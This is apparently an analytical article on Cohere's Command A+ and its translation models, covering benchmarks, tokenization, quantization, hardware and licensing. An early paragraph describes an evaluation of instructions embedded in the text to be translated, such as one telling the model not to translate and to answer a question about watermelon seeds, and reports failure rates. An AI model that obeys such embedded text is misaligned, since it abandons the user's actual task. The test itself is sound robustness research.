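Deep Translation, which led on both tests, is a procedure that needs only one running copy of Command A Translate and no other models. *Cohere Targets Enterprise AI Translation with Command A Translate*, an article in the translation trade publication Slator, describes it as a multi-step workflow that improves a draft before delivering it. Kocmi and colleagues chose not to publish the steps.

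They also tested whether instructions in the source text could distract the models from translating it. In one example, the text to be translated into Czech told the model not to translate it and to say what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. A translator should put that sentence into Czech. On 817 such questions per language, Command A Translate failed an average of 0.3% of the time, compared with 29.5% for DeepSeek V3 and 35.5% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Deep Translation failed on 4.8% overall but on more than half of the Korean examples, perhaps because its own instructions are more complicated. For a company that automatically translates messages from strangers, this reliability could matter more than a one-point gain in xCOMET. Cohere's launch post for Command A+ has no comparable figure.

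Human raters assessed CommandA-WMT, Cohere's competition entry, rather than Command A Translate itself. The entry combined Command A Translate with a second fine-tuned model for unsupported languages and added editing steps. The raters scored it above the general Command A in five of the seven language pairs in which they judged both. But in Egyptian Arabic it scored 34.6, compared with 74.0 for Command A. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the lower score to fine-tuning only on Modern Standard Arabic.

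### From 23 languages to 48

When Command A Translate came out, Kocmi told Slator that the next challenge was "to maintain that quality in the upcoming core general model release". When Cohere launched Command A+, it did not publish a comparison with Command A Translate that would have shown whether it had succeeded. Its chart of multilingual results compared the new model with Command A Reasoning, which it had not built for translation. In the text of the launch post, Cohere says only that translation and multilingual reasoning improved.

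The translation half of that chart uses WMT24++, averaged over 50 language varieties, including two forms each of Arabic, Portuguese and Chinese. The original test had no Irish or Maltese, so Cohere made those translations itself. It also converted the Serbian text to the Cyrillic alphabet. Cohere therefore had some control over the test, but its additions could have only a small effect on the average score. If a model gained 10 points on both Irish and Maltese, its average would rise by only 0.4 points.

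The reasoning half is the AIME 2025 mathematics questions in Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Cohere translated them with Command A Translate, so it used the old translator in testing the replacement. A mistranslated condition could make a problem unsolvable, which would lower both models' scores. The comparison between them would still be reasonably fair, but a gap between a model's English and Arabic scores could come from the translation as well as the model.

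In a September 2026 paper on Cohere's next translation model, Kocmi and colleagues reported that Command A+ scored 81.0 on WMT24++, compared with 76.9 for Command A Translate. Command A Translate's average is seven points below its 2025 score, almost certainly because the new average covers many languages the model was never meant to support.

The paper also has results for WMT26, a newer test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded each translation separately for accuracy of meaning and for fluency, and the team averaged the two grades. Overall, Command A+ scored 76.5 and Command A Translate 70.0. The scores for individual languages show where the difference came from:

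| Language | Supported by Command A Translate | Command A Translate | Command A+ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Yes | 84.2 | 85.5 | +1.3 |
| German | Yes | 83.4 | 84.5 | +1.1 |
| Hindi | Yes | 77.2 | 79.4 | +2.2 |
| Japanese | Yes | 79.2 | 79.4 | +0.2 |
| Dutch | Yes | 82.9 | 82.9 | 0 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Yes, as Arabic | 81.7 | 71.8 | -9.9 |
| Danish | No | 75.3 | 85.0 | +9.7 |
| Bengali | No | 63.7 | 79.3 | +15.6 |
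| Bulgarian | No | 59.7 | 75.4 | +15.7 |
| Finnish | No | 62.1 | 78.2 | +16.1 |
| Estonian | No | 51.1 | 65.9 | +14.8 |

Greek, Hebrew and Italian also improved by 2 points or less. Most of the overall gain therefore seems to come from languages that Command A Translate did not officially support. In the languages it did support, Command A+ roughly matched the dedicated translator, which is a good result for a general model. However, the team left reasoning on for Command A+, which gave it some advantage because Command A Translate doesn't reason.

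The largest loss in the table is in Arabic, the only field whose experts passed the strict test for a separate compartment. This is hard to reconcile with the human ratings from 2025, in which the fine-tuned competition entry did badly in Egyptian Arabic. That entry was a different system, and it was graded by people, not by a language model. A company that needs Egyptian Arabic would have to compare the two models on its own texts.

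Command A+ also scored lower than Command A Translate (73.7 versus 79.5) on structured translation, in which a model translates the words inside a web page or data file without breaking the code around them. A broken file can stop a web page from displaying, so this loss could outweigh a small improvement in wording.

### Fewer tokens for the same text

Command A+ has a new tokenizer that splits text in many languages into fewer tokens. Developers build a tokenizer by finding character sequences that occur often in a sample of text and giving each its own token. If the sample contains little Korean, few Korean words get their own token, and the tokenizer splits the others into fragments. The model then needs more steps to write a Korean sentence than an English one with the same meaning.

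Cohere reports that tokenization became 20% more efficient for Arabic, 18% for Japanese and 16% for Korean. The table applies these figures to a document that took 10,000 tokens under the old tokenizer. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, that document would have cost 10 cents. The calculations assume that "20% more efficient" means 20% fewer tokens.

| Language | Tokens now | Cost now | Old tokens' worth of text in a 128,000-token window |
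|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 8,000 | 8.0 cents | 160,000 |
| Japanese | 8,200 | 8.2 cents | about 156,000 |
| Korean | 8,400 | 8.4 cents | about 152,000 |

If Cohere instead means that each token covers 20% more text, the Arabic document would take about 8,300 tokens. A customer who runs the model on its own hardware doesn't pay per token, but saves time because the model generates fewer of them. The last column shows that the new tokenizer also makes up for a small part of the context window lost since Command A, which held 256,000 of the old tokens.

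The saving disappears if the model reasons at length before it translates. In the Arabic example, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would bring the total back to 10,000.

### North Small Translate

On 10 September 2026, Cohere released North Small Translate, a dedicated translator for more than 50 languages and regional variants. It is a mixture-of-experts model with the same numbers of total and active parameters as Command A+. It accepts only text, up to 16,000 tokens at a time.

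Kocmi and colleagues describe the new translator as "built on top of Command A+", but they appear to have started from its base model rather than the finished product. Their first training step taught the base model general instruction following and extended it from 35 languages to 50, while the finished Command A+ could already follow instructions and supported 48.

Cohere says it made a separate model for speed. Most language models translate best when they reason first, but companies translate in such volume that long reasoning takes too much time and computing power. Cohere therefore trained North Small Translate to answer directly. *Introducing North Small Translate* (2026) puts the model's average cost per translation task at $0.000676, compared with $0.005158 for Command A+, more than seven times as much. The two models have the same number of active parameters, so most of the difference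 probably comes from reasoning tokens.

This reason explains why a translator shouldn't reason, but it doesn't fully explain why it needs its own parameters. Developers can also switch off reasoning in Command A+, and Kocmi and colleagues don't report how well it translates that way. Their other results give a stronger reason, which is that training for translation raised quality a great deal. They scored the model after each of its five steps on WMT25 texts, averaged over 14 languages:

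| Training step | Score |
|---|---|
| Broad supervised fine-tuning, including the merge of four models | 71.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on translation and related tasks | 76.2 |
| Preference training | 80.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.0 |
| Light preference training on remaining problems | 81.8 |

The second preference step was partly meant to repair damage from reinforcement learning, which had made translations more accurate overall but worse in a few languages with little training data. They got worse because the language model that scored the translations was weak in those languages.

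Cohere also changed how it looked for difficult texts. After the first step, the model translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, so it could learn little from most of them. The team had an early version of the model translate each text, rather than using Sentinel to predict difficulty, and kept the texts where the model made serious mistakes or where a human translation was better.

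The preference pairs changed as well. One model marked the errors in a draft translation and another corrected them, and they repeated this until no major errors remained or they had made ten attempts. The corrected draft became the better answer in the pair and the original the worse one. The two versions therefore differ mainly where the draft was wrong, whereas a human translation may also differ from the model's in many harmless ways. Kocmi and colleagues credit this method with the largest improvements in the preference step.

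They compared all three Cohere models on five tests:

| Test | Command A Translate | Command A+ | North Small Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT26, graded by a language model | 70.0 | 76.5 | 83.6 |
| WMT24++, scored with xCOMET | 76.9 | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| Using the terms in a supplied glossary | 56.9 | 68.7 | 89.7 |
| Translating about 9,900 words in one request | 0.0 | 30.5 | 48.9 |
| Structured translation | 79.5 | 73.7 | 93.7 |

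Cohere interprets WMT26 scores from 60 to 80 as good translations with major errors, and scores above 80 as translations that are perfect or have minor errors. Command A+ averages between 60 and 80, and North Small Translate averages above 80. Command A Translate scored zero on the long text, probably because the text's 9,900 English words exceed the model's limit of 8,000 tokens.

The structured test favours the new translator because Cohere drew part of the test from the same kind of data it used in training. The glossary test comes from WMT, and the 21-point gap there would matter to a manufacturer whose manuals must always use the same name for a part.

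North Small Translate also has an "agentic" mode, in which the same model drafts a translation, marks its errors and then corrects them. The mode raised the WMT26 score only from 83.6 to 84.4 and slightly lowered the scores for glossaries, long texts and structured files.

### How far to trust the new translator's lead

In the first two rows of the table, Command A+ was 0.4 points ahead of the new translator on WMT24++ but 7.1 points behind on WMT26. Kocmi and colleagues consider the older test nearly solved for widely used languages. When people checked the same system on both tests, they found major errors in 15.8% of the WMT24 segments and 24.0% of the WMT26 segments. With so few errors left on the older test, differences in xCOMET scores may reflect the metric's bias toward certain words.

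They also checked the metrics against human ratings of 24,000 translated segments. The language-model judge agreed with people on 51.0% of comparisons between translations, counting ties, and xCOMET agreed on 44.9%, so neither is a close substitute for human readers. North Small Translate had an advantage when a language model did the grading, because Cohere had used language-model judges to select its training data and reward its answers.

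An outside ranking gives the same order. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) used a small OpenAI model to mark errors in the WMT26 entries across 21 language pairs. North Small Translate, which Cohere entered as "Cohere CAT+", had an average rank of 6.4, compared with 16.9 for Command A+, and was ahead of it in every pair.

This ranking also relies on a language model, and some of its results look odd. Machine translations corrected by people came first, but translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, well below several machine systems. Kim and colleagues suggest that their method may give higher scores to polished text, or lower scores to human translations that depart from the structure of the original. They published before the official human ratings came out, so they could not check either explanation.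 A dedicated translation model might benefit from the same bias, but a lead in all 21 pairs is unlikely to be due to chance.

Cohere released the better translator's parameters for non-commercial use only, unlike those of Command A+. A business has to arrange a commercial licence or use the translation software of RWS, the language-services company that helped to develop the model. A business that also wants an agent that can read images and call tools has to run Command A+ alongside the translator, so it again needs two large models.

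## What it takes to run one model instead of four

A customer who runs a language model on its own premises pays mainly for GPUs. Command A+ needs at least two of NVIDIA's H100s, or one of the newer B200s. Two H100s are less hardware than three or four of the older models would take, but twice the minimum for Command A Reasoning alone.

### Fitting 218 billion parameters into memory

A GPU works fast only on numbers in its own memory, so a model's parameters have to fit there. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a B200 about 180. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, 218 billion parameters take up 436 gigabytes. Cohere also offers 8-bit and 4-bit versions, and gives a minimum number of GPUs for each:

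| Version | Parameters × bits | H100s (total memory) | B200s (total memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 436 GB | 8 (640 GB) | 4 (720 GB) |
| 8-bit | 218 GB | 4 (320 GB) | 2 (360 GB) |
| 4-bit | 109 GB | 2 (160 GB) | 1 (180 GB) |

Six H100s could hold the 16-bit version, but software usually splits a model evenly over two, four or eight GPUs.

The 4-bit version is larger than 109 gigabytes because Cohere reduced only the experts to 4 bits. By the rough estimate from the model's two parameter counts, the experts that the router chooses among hold about 206 billion parameters and everything else about 12 billion. The 4-bit format also stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 parameters, which adds half a bit to each:

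$$206 \times \frac{4.5}{8} + 12 \times 2 \approx 140 \text{ gigabytes}$$

The converted files from coder543 give a partial check. The 16-bit file is 437 gigabytes, almost exactly as calculated. The files at about 4 bits range from 118 to 133 gigabytes, but they use different formats and leave out image input.

Two H100s therefore have about 20 gigabytes left for everything else, including the numbers that the model stores for each token it has read. A full context window takes up about 4 gigabytes, so at most four or five conversations of that length fit at once. Two H100s are enough to run the model, but a company with hundreds of employees using it simultaneously would need more.

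Each token uses only 25 billion parameters, but all 218 billion have to stay in memory because the router can pick different experts for the next token. If it picked eight of the 128 experts at random, the chance that a given expert went unused for $n$ tokens would be $(120/128)^n$. After 100 tokens that is about 0.2%, so even a short answer would use nearly the whole network.

A customer could keep the experts in the computer's ordinary memory and copy them to the GPU when the router picks them. But the experts for one token take up about 7 gigabytes at 4 bits, and a typical link to a GPU carries about 64 gigabytes a second. If the software had to copy all of those experts for each token, the model could generate only about nine tokens a second.

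### Two customers

Cohere has given different hardware figures for the older models. When it launched Command A Reasoning, Cohere wrote that the model could run on a single H100 with a context window of 128,000 tokens, or on two or more GPUs with 256,000. Cohere's documentation instead recommends four H100s for production.

These figures describe different ways of running Command A. Its 111 billion parameters take up 222 gigabytes at 16 bits, which fits on four H100s with room for many users. Even the 8-bit version would be too large for one H100, so the launch claim must refer to about 4 bits, or 56 gigabytes. Command A+ needs at least two H100s, so the fair comparison is with Command A's minimum of one. Cohere doesn't seem to have published a production recommendation for Command A+.

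An insurer that runs only Command A Reasoning, on one H100, would have to buy a second H100 or replace the first with a B200 to switch to Command A+. It would get a better model that also reads images, but if the old one was good enough, it would be buying hardware for abilities it may not use. An insurer that already has two H100s needs no new hardware, but it may lose half of its context window.

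A manufacturer might run Command A Reasoning for agents, Command A Vision for scanned forms and Command A Translate for manuals. It might also have kept Command A for quick answers, though Command A Reasoning can give those with its reasoning switched off. All four models are almost the same size, so this table assumes that each could run on one H100 at 4 bits. The third column gives each model two, the number that Cohere lists for Command A:

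| Older models in use | H100s at one each | H100s at two each | H100s for Command A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

With the tightest packing, the customer breaks even at two models and starts to save at three. The saving may be smaller in practice, because four busy GPUs can do more work than two. A manufacturer that keeps all its models busy all day might need a second copy of Command A+. But if the models are busy at different times, one shared model makes better use of the hardware, since a GPU that holds only a translation model is idle whenever nobody is translating.

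The saving also depends on Command A+ being good enough at every job. Adding North Small Translate for the manuals would take another 218 billion parameters.

### How Cohere made the 4-bit version

Quantization means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits. In the name W4A4, W stands for weights (the model's parameters) and A for activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs). Cohere reduced both to 4 bits in the experts, using an NVIDIA format called NVFP4.

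Four bits allow only 16 codes. In NVFP4, they represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To fit a model's parameters to this short list, the software divides them into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scale factor. In this simplified example, the largest parameter in the block is 0.120, so the scale factor is 0.120 / 6 = 0.020:

| Original parameter | Divided by 0.020 | Nearest value on the list | Restored parameter |
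|---|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | 6.00 | 6 | 0.120 |
| 0.052 | 2.60 | 3 | 0.060 |
| -0.031 | -1.55 | -1.5 | -0.030 |
| 0.004 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.000 |

The largest parameter keeps its value, but the smallest becomes zero. One unusually large number in a block can turn several small ones into zeros this way, so smaller blocks help. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, note that a rival 4-bit format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32. NVFP4 also has a second scale factor for each whole table of parameters, so it can cover a wider range of sizes.

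Cohere left attention at full precision, including the numbers the model stores for earlier tokens. This takes little extra memory, because the experts hold about 94% of the parameters.

The company then trained the rounded model to imitate the original, a method called quantization-aware distillation. At each position in a text, the original model (the teacher) gives every possible next token a probability, and the rounded model (the student) does the same. Training reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures:

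$$D = \sum_{y} p_{\text{teacher}}(y) \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{p_{\text{student}}(y)}$$

The sum covers every token $y$ in the vocabulary. If only two tokens were possible, and the teacher gave them probabilities of 80% and 20% while the student gave them 60% and 40%, the divergence would be 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. It is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

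Rounding makes this training difficult because a tiny change to a parameter usually leaves its rounded value the same, so training gets no signal about which way to move it. Cohere used the standard workaround of keeping a precise copy of each parameter. The student rounds this copy when it predicts a token, but the step that calculates corrections ignores the rounding. Small corrections add up in the precise copy until the rounded value moves to the next value on the list.

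Cohere could have trained the rounded model on correct answers instead. Xin and colleagues compared the two approaches on NVIDIA's own models, using the AIME 2025 mathematics questions among other tests:

| Model | Original | Rounded, no training | Trained on example answers | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1 (49 billion parameters) | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Nemotron Nano V2 (9 billion) | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
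| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 (7 billion) | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

AceReason learned much of its mathematics through reinforcement learning. Training it on example answers from an earlier stage damaged those skills more than rounding had. Distillation avoids this because it trains the model to match the finished model's own behaviour. AceReason regained most of its lost mathematics score even when the distillation used only code data.

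### Long reasoning and rounding errors

A model generates each token based on the ones before it. If rounding causes a wrong digit early in a calculation, every later step may build on that digit. Longer reasoning gives rounding more chances to cause such an error.

Suppose rounding causes one serious mistake per 10,000 tokens on average, and the model never recovers from it. Then 95% of its 500-token answers would avoid such a mistake, but only 37% of its 10,000-token answers and 4% of its 32,000-token answers would. Real models often correct their mistakes, so the decline should be much slower, but a test with short answers could still miss most of the damage.

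Cohere had already met this problem in its own software. *Production-Ready W4A8* (2026), which Cohere published a month before Command A+, describes an earlier format with 4-bit parameters and 8-bit activations. An early model from that work did noticeably worse in North. Most of the errors came in agentic tasks with long contexts, often well over 20,000 tokens.

The cause was the sample text Cohere had used to decide how to round. It consisted of chats of up to 2,000 tokens, so Cohere replaced it with records of agents at work, up to 64,000 tokens long. Quality still fell short because the same system prompts and tool descriptions appeared repeatedly and dominated the statistics. It met Cohere's standard only after the company excluded that repeated text from the calculation.

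### How much quality the 4-bit version loses

Cohere calls the differences between the three versions of Command A+ "negligible" on the model card and "imperceptible" in the launch post. It gives no scores to support either claim, and no one else appears to have published a side-by-side test. Salomone and colleagues got almost the same results from the 4-bit and 16-bit versions in their search for compartments, but they measured the effect of switching experts off, not how well each version solves problems.

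Results from other large models make a small loss plausible. Xin and colleagues rounded DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, to NVFP4 without distillation. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics questions stayed at 80.0, and its score on the GPQA Diamond science questions fell from 69.7 to 69.2. Their 253-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron Ultra lost 0.9 points on GPQA Diamond and gained one point on AIME 2024. Small models generally lost more. Command A+ is close in size to Llama Nemotron Ultra and had the benefit of distillation.

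However, none of these tests has an agent work through many steps with tools, which is where Cohere found the damage in its earlier format. A company that plans to use Command A+ for such work could rent enough GPUs to run the 16-bit version for a few days and compare the two versions on its own tasks.

### Speed

Cohere compared the speed of Command A+ and Command A Reasoning on a server with eight B200 GPUs, running vLLM. The prompts were programming problems of about 3,000 tokens, and answers could be up to 8,000 tokens long. At the same precision and with the same number of simultaneous requests, Command A+ generated up to 63% more tokens per second, and the wait for the first token was up to 17% shorter. The 4-bit version was another 47% faster and cut the wait by a further 13%.

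Cohere's release note gives the total as up to 110% more throughput and 30% less latency, the sums of the percentages in the launch post. Successive gains should be multiplied, which gives about 140% more throughput (1.63 × 1.47 ≈ 2.4) and about 28% less latency (0.83 × 0.87 ≈ 0.72). Adding would be correct if Cohere also measured the second set of gains against Command A Reasoning, but the launch post doesn't make this clear.

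A customer with two H100s is unlikely to get these speeds. It would have fewer GPUs, and it would benefit less from the 4-bit version because H100s have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. The software has to convert the parameters to a larger format before multiplying them, so most of the benefit comes from moving less data. The gain probably also shrinks on long documents, because attention takes up more of the time and Cohere left it at full precision.

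VentureBeat reported from Cohere's charts that the 4-bit version reached 375 tokens per second with few simultaneous requests and produced its first token after 113 milliseconds. Artificial Analysis measured 172 tokens per second through Cohere's online service, whose hardware and load are unknown, and a wait of about 18 seconds before the first token of the answer. Cohere may have timed the first token of the model's reasoning, so a user who sees only the answer waits much longer than 113 milliseconds.

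The gain in speed is much smaller than the saving in arithmetic. Saxena, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts*, explain that when a GPU serves few users, it spends most of its time fetching parameters from its memory. A dense model fetches all of them at every step, however many tokens it is processing. A mixture-of-experts model fetches only the experts it needs, but different tokens need different ones. If the router in Command A+ picked at random, the amounts would be roughly these:

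| Tokens processed at once | Share of experts in use | Command A+ fetches | Command A Reasoning fetches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 25 billion parameters | 111 billion |
| 4 | 23% | 59 billion | 111 billion |
| 8 | 40% | 95 billion | 111 billion |
| 16 | 64% | 145 billion | 111 billion |
| 32 | 87% | 192 billion | 111 billion |

When processing about ten or more tokens at once, the newer model has to fetch more weights than the old one. In real text, similar requests share experts, so the crossover probably comes at a higher number of tokens. At very high loads, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and the newer model's smaller number of active parameters helps again.

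### Guessing several tokens ahead

Cohere reports that speculative decoding gives a further speedup of 1.5 to 1.6 times for both text and images. In this technique, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Suppose the text so far is "The lease ends on the" and the draft model predicts "last day in". The large model accepts "last" and "day" but replaces "in" with "of", so a single step produces three tokens.

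Checking several tokens takes little longer than writing one, because the GPU fetches the parameters only once and has computing power to spare. According to NVIDIA, the large model discards any of the draft model's guesses that fail this check, so the output is the same as it would be without the draft model, unless the developer loosens the rule for accepting guesses.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate this because checking extra guesses can mean fetching more experts. By the estimate in the table, checking three guesses along with the next token raises the amount fetched for one user from 25 billion parameters to 59 billion, while a dense model fetches the same amount either way. Saxena and colleagues found that speculative decoding was ineffective on mixture-of-experts models for this reason. But *MoESD* (2025) reports that at medium loads these models gain more from it than dense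 ones do. The two results are compatible because with a few dozen users the GPU is already fetching nearly all the experts, so the extra guesses add little to the amount fetched.

Cohere's *Hardware-aware dynamic speculative decoding* (2026) reports the same pattern in tests of Cohere's own models. For the dense Command A, the best number of guesses fell steadily as the load grew. With 128 or more simultaneous requests, always making three guesses was slower than making none, because the GPUs no longer had spare computing power. For Command A+, three guesses were best at most loads, and five were best between 16 and 32 requests. In practice, the fifth guess added no speed, probably because Cohere had trained the draft model to predict only one token ahead, which made its later guesses less reliable.

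Cohere's start-up command for the downloadable model doesn't turn on speculative decoding, so customers who run the model themselves may have to set it up to get this gain.

### A smaller context window and longer answers

Command A+ can take in up to 128,000 tokens, half as many as Command A and Command A Reasoning, but it can write up to 64,000, twice as many as Command A Reasoning. Customers who ran Command A Reasoning on a single GPU were already limited to 128,000 input tokens, so the lower limit doesn't affect them.

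Cohere hasn't explained why it cut the context window. Memory alone is an unlikely reason, since a window of 256,000 tokens would take up about 8 gigabytes by the earlier estimate, and even the smallest recommended setup has room for that.

Cohere's documentation gives Command A+ a context window of 128,000 tokens, which is the number to use when deciding whether a set of documents will fit. Artificial Analysis lists 192,000, almost certainly because it adds the 64,000 tokens of output that Cohere states to the 128,000 of input.

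The context limit may be lower in the 4-bit version. A user submitted edits on Cohere Labs' download pages to "correct" the maximum context length to 200,000 tokens for the 16-bit and 8-bit versions and 128,000 for the 4-bit version. In vLLM, this setting covers input and output together. If the edits are right, a customer who wants the 4-bit model to write up to 64,000 tokens can give it only about 64,000 tokens of input.

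### From a non-commercial licence to Apache 2.0

According to VentureBeat, Cohere released earlier models such as Command R and Command R+ under a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use. Companies that wanted to use them had to buy a separate licence or pay for access through Cohere's servers. Cohere likewise offered the parameters of Command A Reasoning for research, and told customers who wanted a private installation to ask its sales team for a price.

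Under Apache 2.0, a company can install Command A+, fine-tune it on its own data and sell a product built on it without paying Cohere or asking permission. A customer that moves from one older variant to Command A+ may need more hardware but no longer has to pay for a licence. Cohere's prices for private installations aren't public, so outsiders can't work out whether the licence savings would cover the cost of the extra hardware.

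VentureBeat, citing a post by Gomez, called the licence a first for Cohere. That is too broad if it means the company's first open-source model of any kind, because Cohere's overview also describes Cohere Transcribe, a speech-recognition model dated March 2026, as "open source". The claim is safer if limited to the Command series of language models. Cohere later went back to non-commercial terms for North Small Translate.

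### The older models are still available

Cohere had not retired any of the four older models by December 2026. Its *Deprecations* page describes a gradual withdrawal process. A "legacy" model no longer gets updates. A "deprecated" one is closed to new customers and gets a shutdown date, after which requests to it fail. In May 2026 the page listed no Command A model for withdrawal. Weeks before launching Command A+, Cohere was still recommending Command A and Command A Reasoning to customers of earlier models it was about to retire.

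Cloud companies set their own retirement dates for the models they host. Oracle's *Model Retirement Dates (Dedicated Mode)* lists Command A, Command A Reasoning and Command A Vision as not yet retired. Oracle promises to keep each model for at least six months after it releases the first replacement. According to Cohere's overview, Oracle doesn't yet offer Command A+, so the model's launch in May may not have started that six-month period.

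A shutdown would end access through Cohere's servers but would not stop copies that customers had already installed on their own machines. Those customers could take their time switching, as far as their licences allow.

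## Command A+ against other open-weight models

At launch, Cohere wrote that Command A+ had scored 37 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, "outperforming other leading open models". The index combines scores from multiple benchmarks, and three Chinese open-weight models had already scored above 50 on it. Cohere's statement is roughly true of open-weight models from outside China, among which Command A+ was about level with the best.

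The text of the launch post doesn't name the models Cohere had in mind. The sentence has a footnote, but the footnote is about NVIDIA software Cohere used in training.

### What the index measured in May 2026

Artificial Analysis revises its index often. Version 4.0, in use from January to June 2026, combined ten tests in four categories, each worth a quarter of the score. Vyas, who describes the main benchmarks on a personal website, lists them by category:

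| Category | Tests |
|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA (office work from 44 occupations), τ²-Bench Telecom |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard, SciCode |
| General | AA-LCR (questions about long documents), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), IFBench |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (2,500 expert-level questions), GPQA Diamond, CritPt (research-level physics) |

Most of these tests report the share of tasks that a model gets right. GDPval-AA instead compares two models' work on the same task, such as making a slide deck or a spreadsheet, without revealing which model made which. It turns the results of many comparisons into a rating.

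Version 4.0 of the index was deliberately harder than the previous version. According to VentureBeat, the top models scored 50 or less on it when it came out, compared with 73 on the previous version. Artificial Analysis estimates the index's margin of error at less than 1% in either direction, so a one-point lead may not reflect a real difference between models.

The index used only English text, so it did not test reading images or working in other languages, the abilities that Command A+ took over from Command A Vision and Command A Translate. The score of 37 mostly measures the abilities the model took over from Command A Reasoning.

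### The field in May 2026

The scores of the three Chinese models in this table come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (30 April 2026). In its review, Artificial Analysis placed Command A+ just above Nemotron 3 Super and also above gpt-oss-120b, but did not give scores for those two models. The score for Mistral Medium 3.5 comes from The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet*, which described the model as roughly on a par with Command A+.

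| Model | Maker | Score (version 4.0) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence | Minimum hardware at about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, China | 54 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Permissive | 8 H100s |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Xiaomi, China | 54 | 1 trillion | 42 billion | Permissive | 8 H100s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 52 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Permissive | 16 H100s or 8 B200s |
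| Command A+ | Cohere, Canada | 37 | 218 billion | 25 billion | Apache 2.0 | 2 H100s |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral, France | About 37 | 128 billion | 128 billion | Modified MIT | 1 or 2 H100s |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA, US | Just below 37 | 120 billion | 12 billion | NVIDIA's own | 1 H100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | Below 37 | 117 billion | 5 billion | Apache 2.0 | 1 H100 |

The hardware column contains estimates based on parameter counts, except for the Command A+ entry. For Kimi K2.6, the size of its predecessor is a closer guide. Artificial Analysis (2026) puts Kimi K2.5, which has the same parameter counts, at about 595 gigabytes at 4 bits, and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. NeuronFeed reports that Mistral considers four GPUs enough for Medium 3.5. This is more than the table lists and is consistent with running the 16-bit version (256 gigabytes of parameters in 320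 gigabytes of memory).

On 30 April, the ten highest-scoring open-weight models were all Chinese. The top two from outside China were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Super. Three weeks later, Command A+ scored just above Nemotron and, according to The Decoder, about level with Gemma. So "outperforming" is accurate when Command A+ is compared with Nemotron 3 Super and gpt-oss-120b, too strong for Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Medium 3.5, and wrong for the top-scoring models.

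Size only partly explained the Chinese lead. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, with about an eighth of the parameters of Command A+, scored 45.8 that April, according to Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis' figures.

Command A+'s score of 37 was still high by the standards of the year before. In spring 2025, the best open-weight model scored 22 on the same scale, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 35. Customers could now run a model themselves that was about as capable, on these tests, as the best one they could have rented a year earlier.

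Mistral AI, like Cohere, replaced several models with one. Its *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* describes the new model as the company's "first flagship merged model", with instruction following, reasoning and coding in a single set of weights. The model replaced a general model and a reasoning model in Mistral's chat product, and a coding model in its programming agent. Mistral kept a dense design, so the model uses about five times as many parameters per token as Command A+. But its context window of 256,000 tokens is twice as long as Command A+'s.

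### Results on the separate tests

Mistral Medium 3.5 is a useful comparison because its overall score was so similar. The next table uses Artificial Analysis' results, some of them republished by LLMBase's *Mistral* and Opper. The last column gives the range for Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro where Artificial Analysis published one:

| Test | Command A+ | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Three leading Chinese models |
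|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Hard | about 25% | 33% | 43–46% |
| SciCode | about 38% | 40% | Not given |
| GPQA Diamond | about 76% | 75% | Not given |
| HLE | about 11% | 13% | 34–36% |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 81% | 94% | Not given |
| IFBench | 74% | 69% | Not given |
| AA-LCR | 53% | 61% | Not given |

Artificial Analysis concluded that Command A+ trailed its peers on the hardest science and on agentic coding. Its largest gap with the Chinese models is on HLE, where they answered about three times as many questions correctly. HLE requires specialised knowledge, and Command A+ seems to have little, judging by its result on AA-Omniscience.

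Command A+ looks better on GPQA Diamond, where it scores 76%. Experts with doctorates average 65%, according to Artificial Analysis. But the best models had reached the test's ceiling by 2026, so Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from the index in September. Each question also has only four options, so guessing would score 25%.

Compared with Mistral's model, Command A+ is better at following precise instructions but weaker on long documents, phone support and terminal work, three areas close to what Cohere built it for. Its 81% on phone support was a large improvement for Cohere, but Mistral's model scored 94%, failing about a third as often.

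Artificial Analysis tests image understanding separately from the index. It measured Command A+ at 63% on MMMU-Pro, the same as Cohere's own figure. That score falls between those of two small closed models, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku at 59% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano at 65%.

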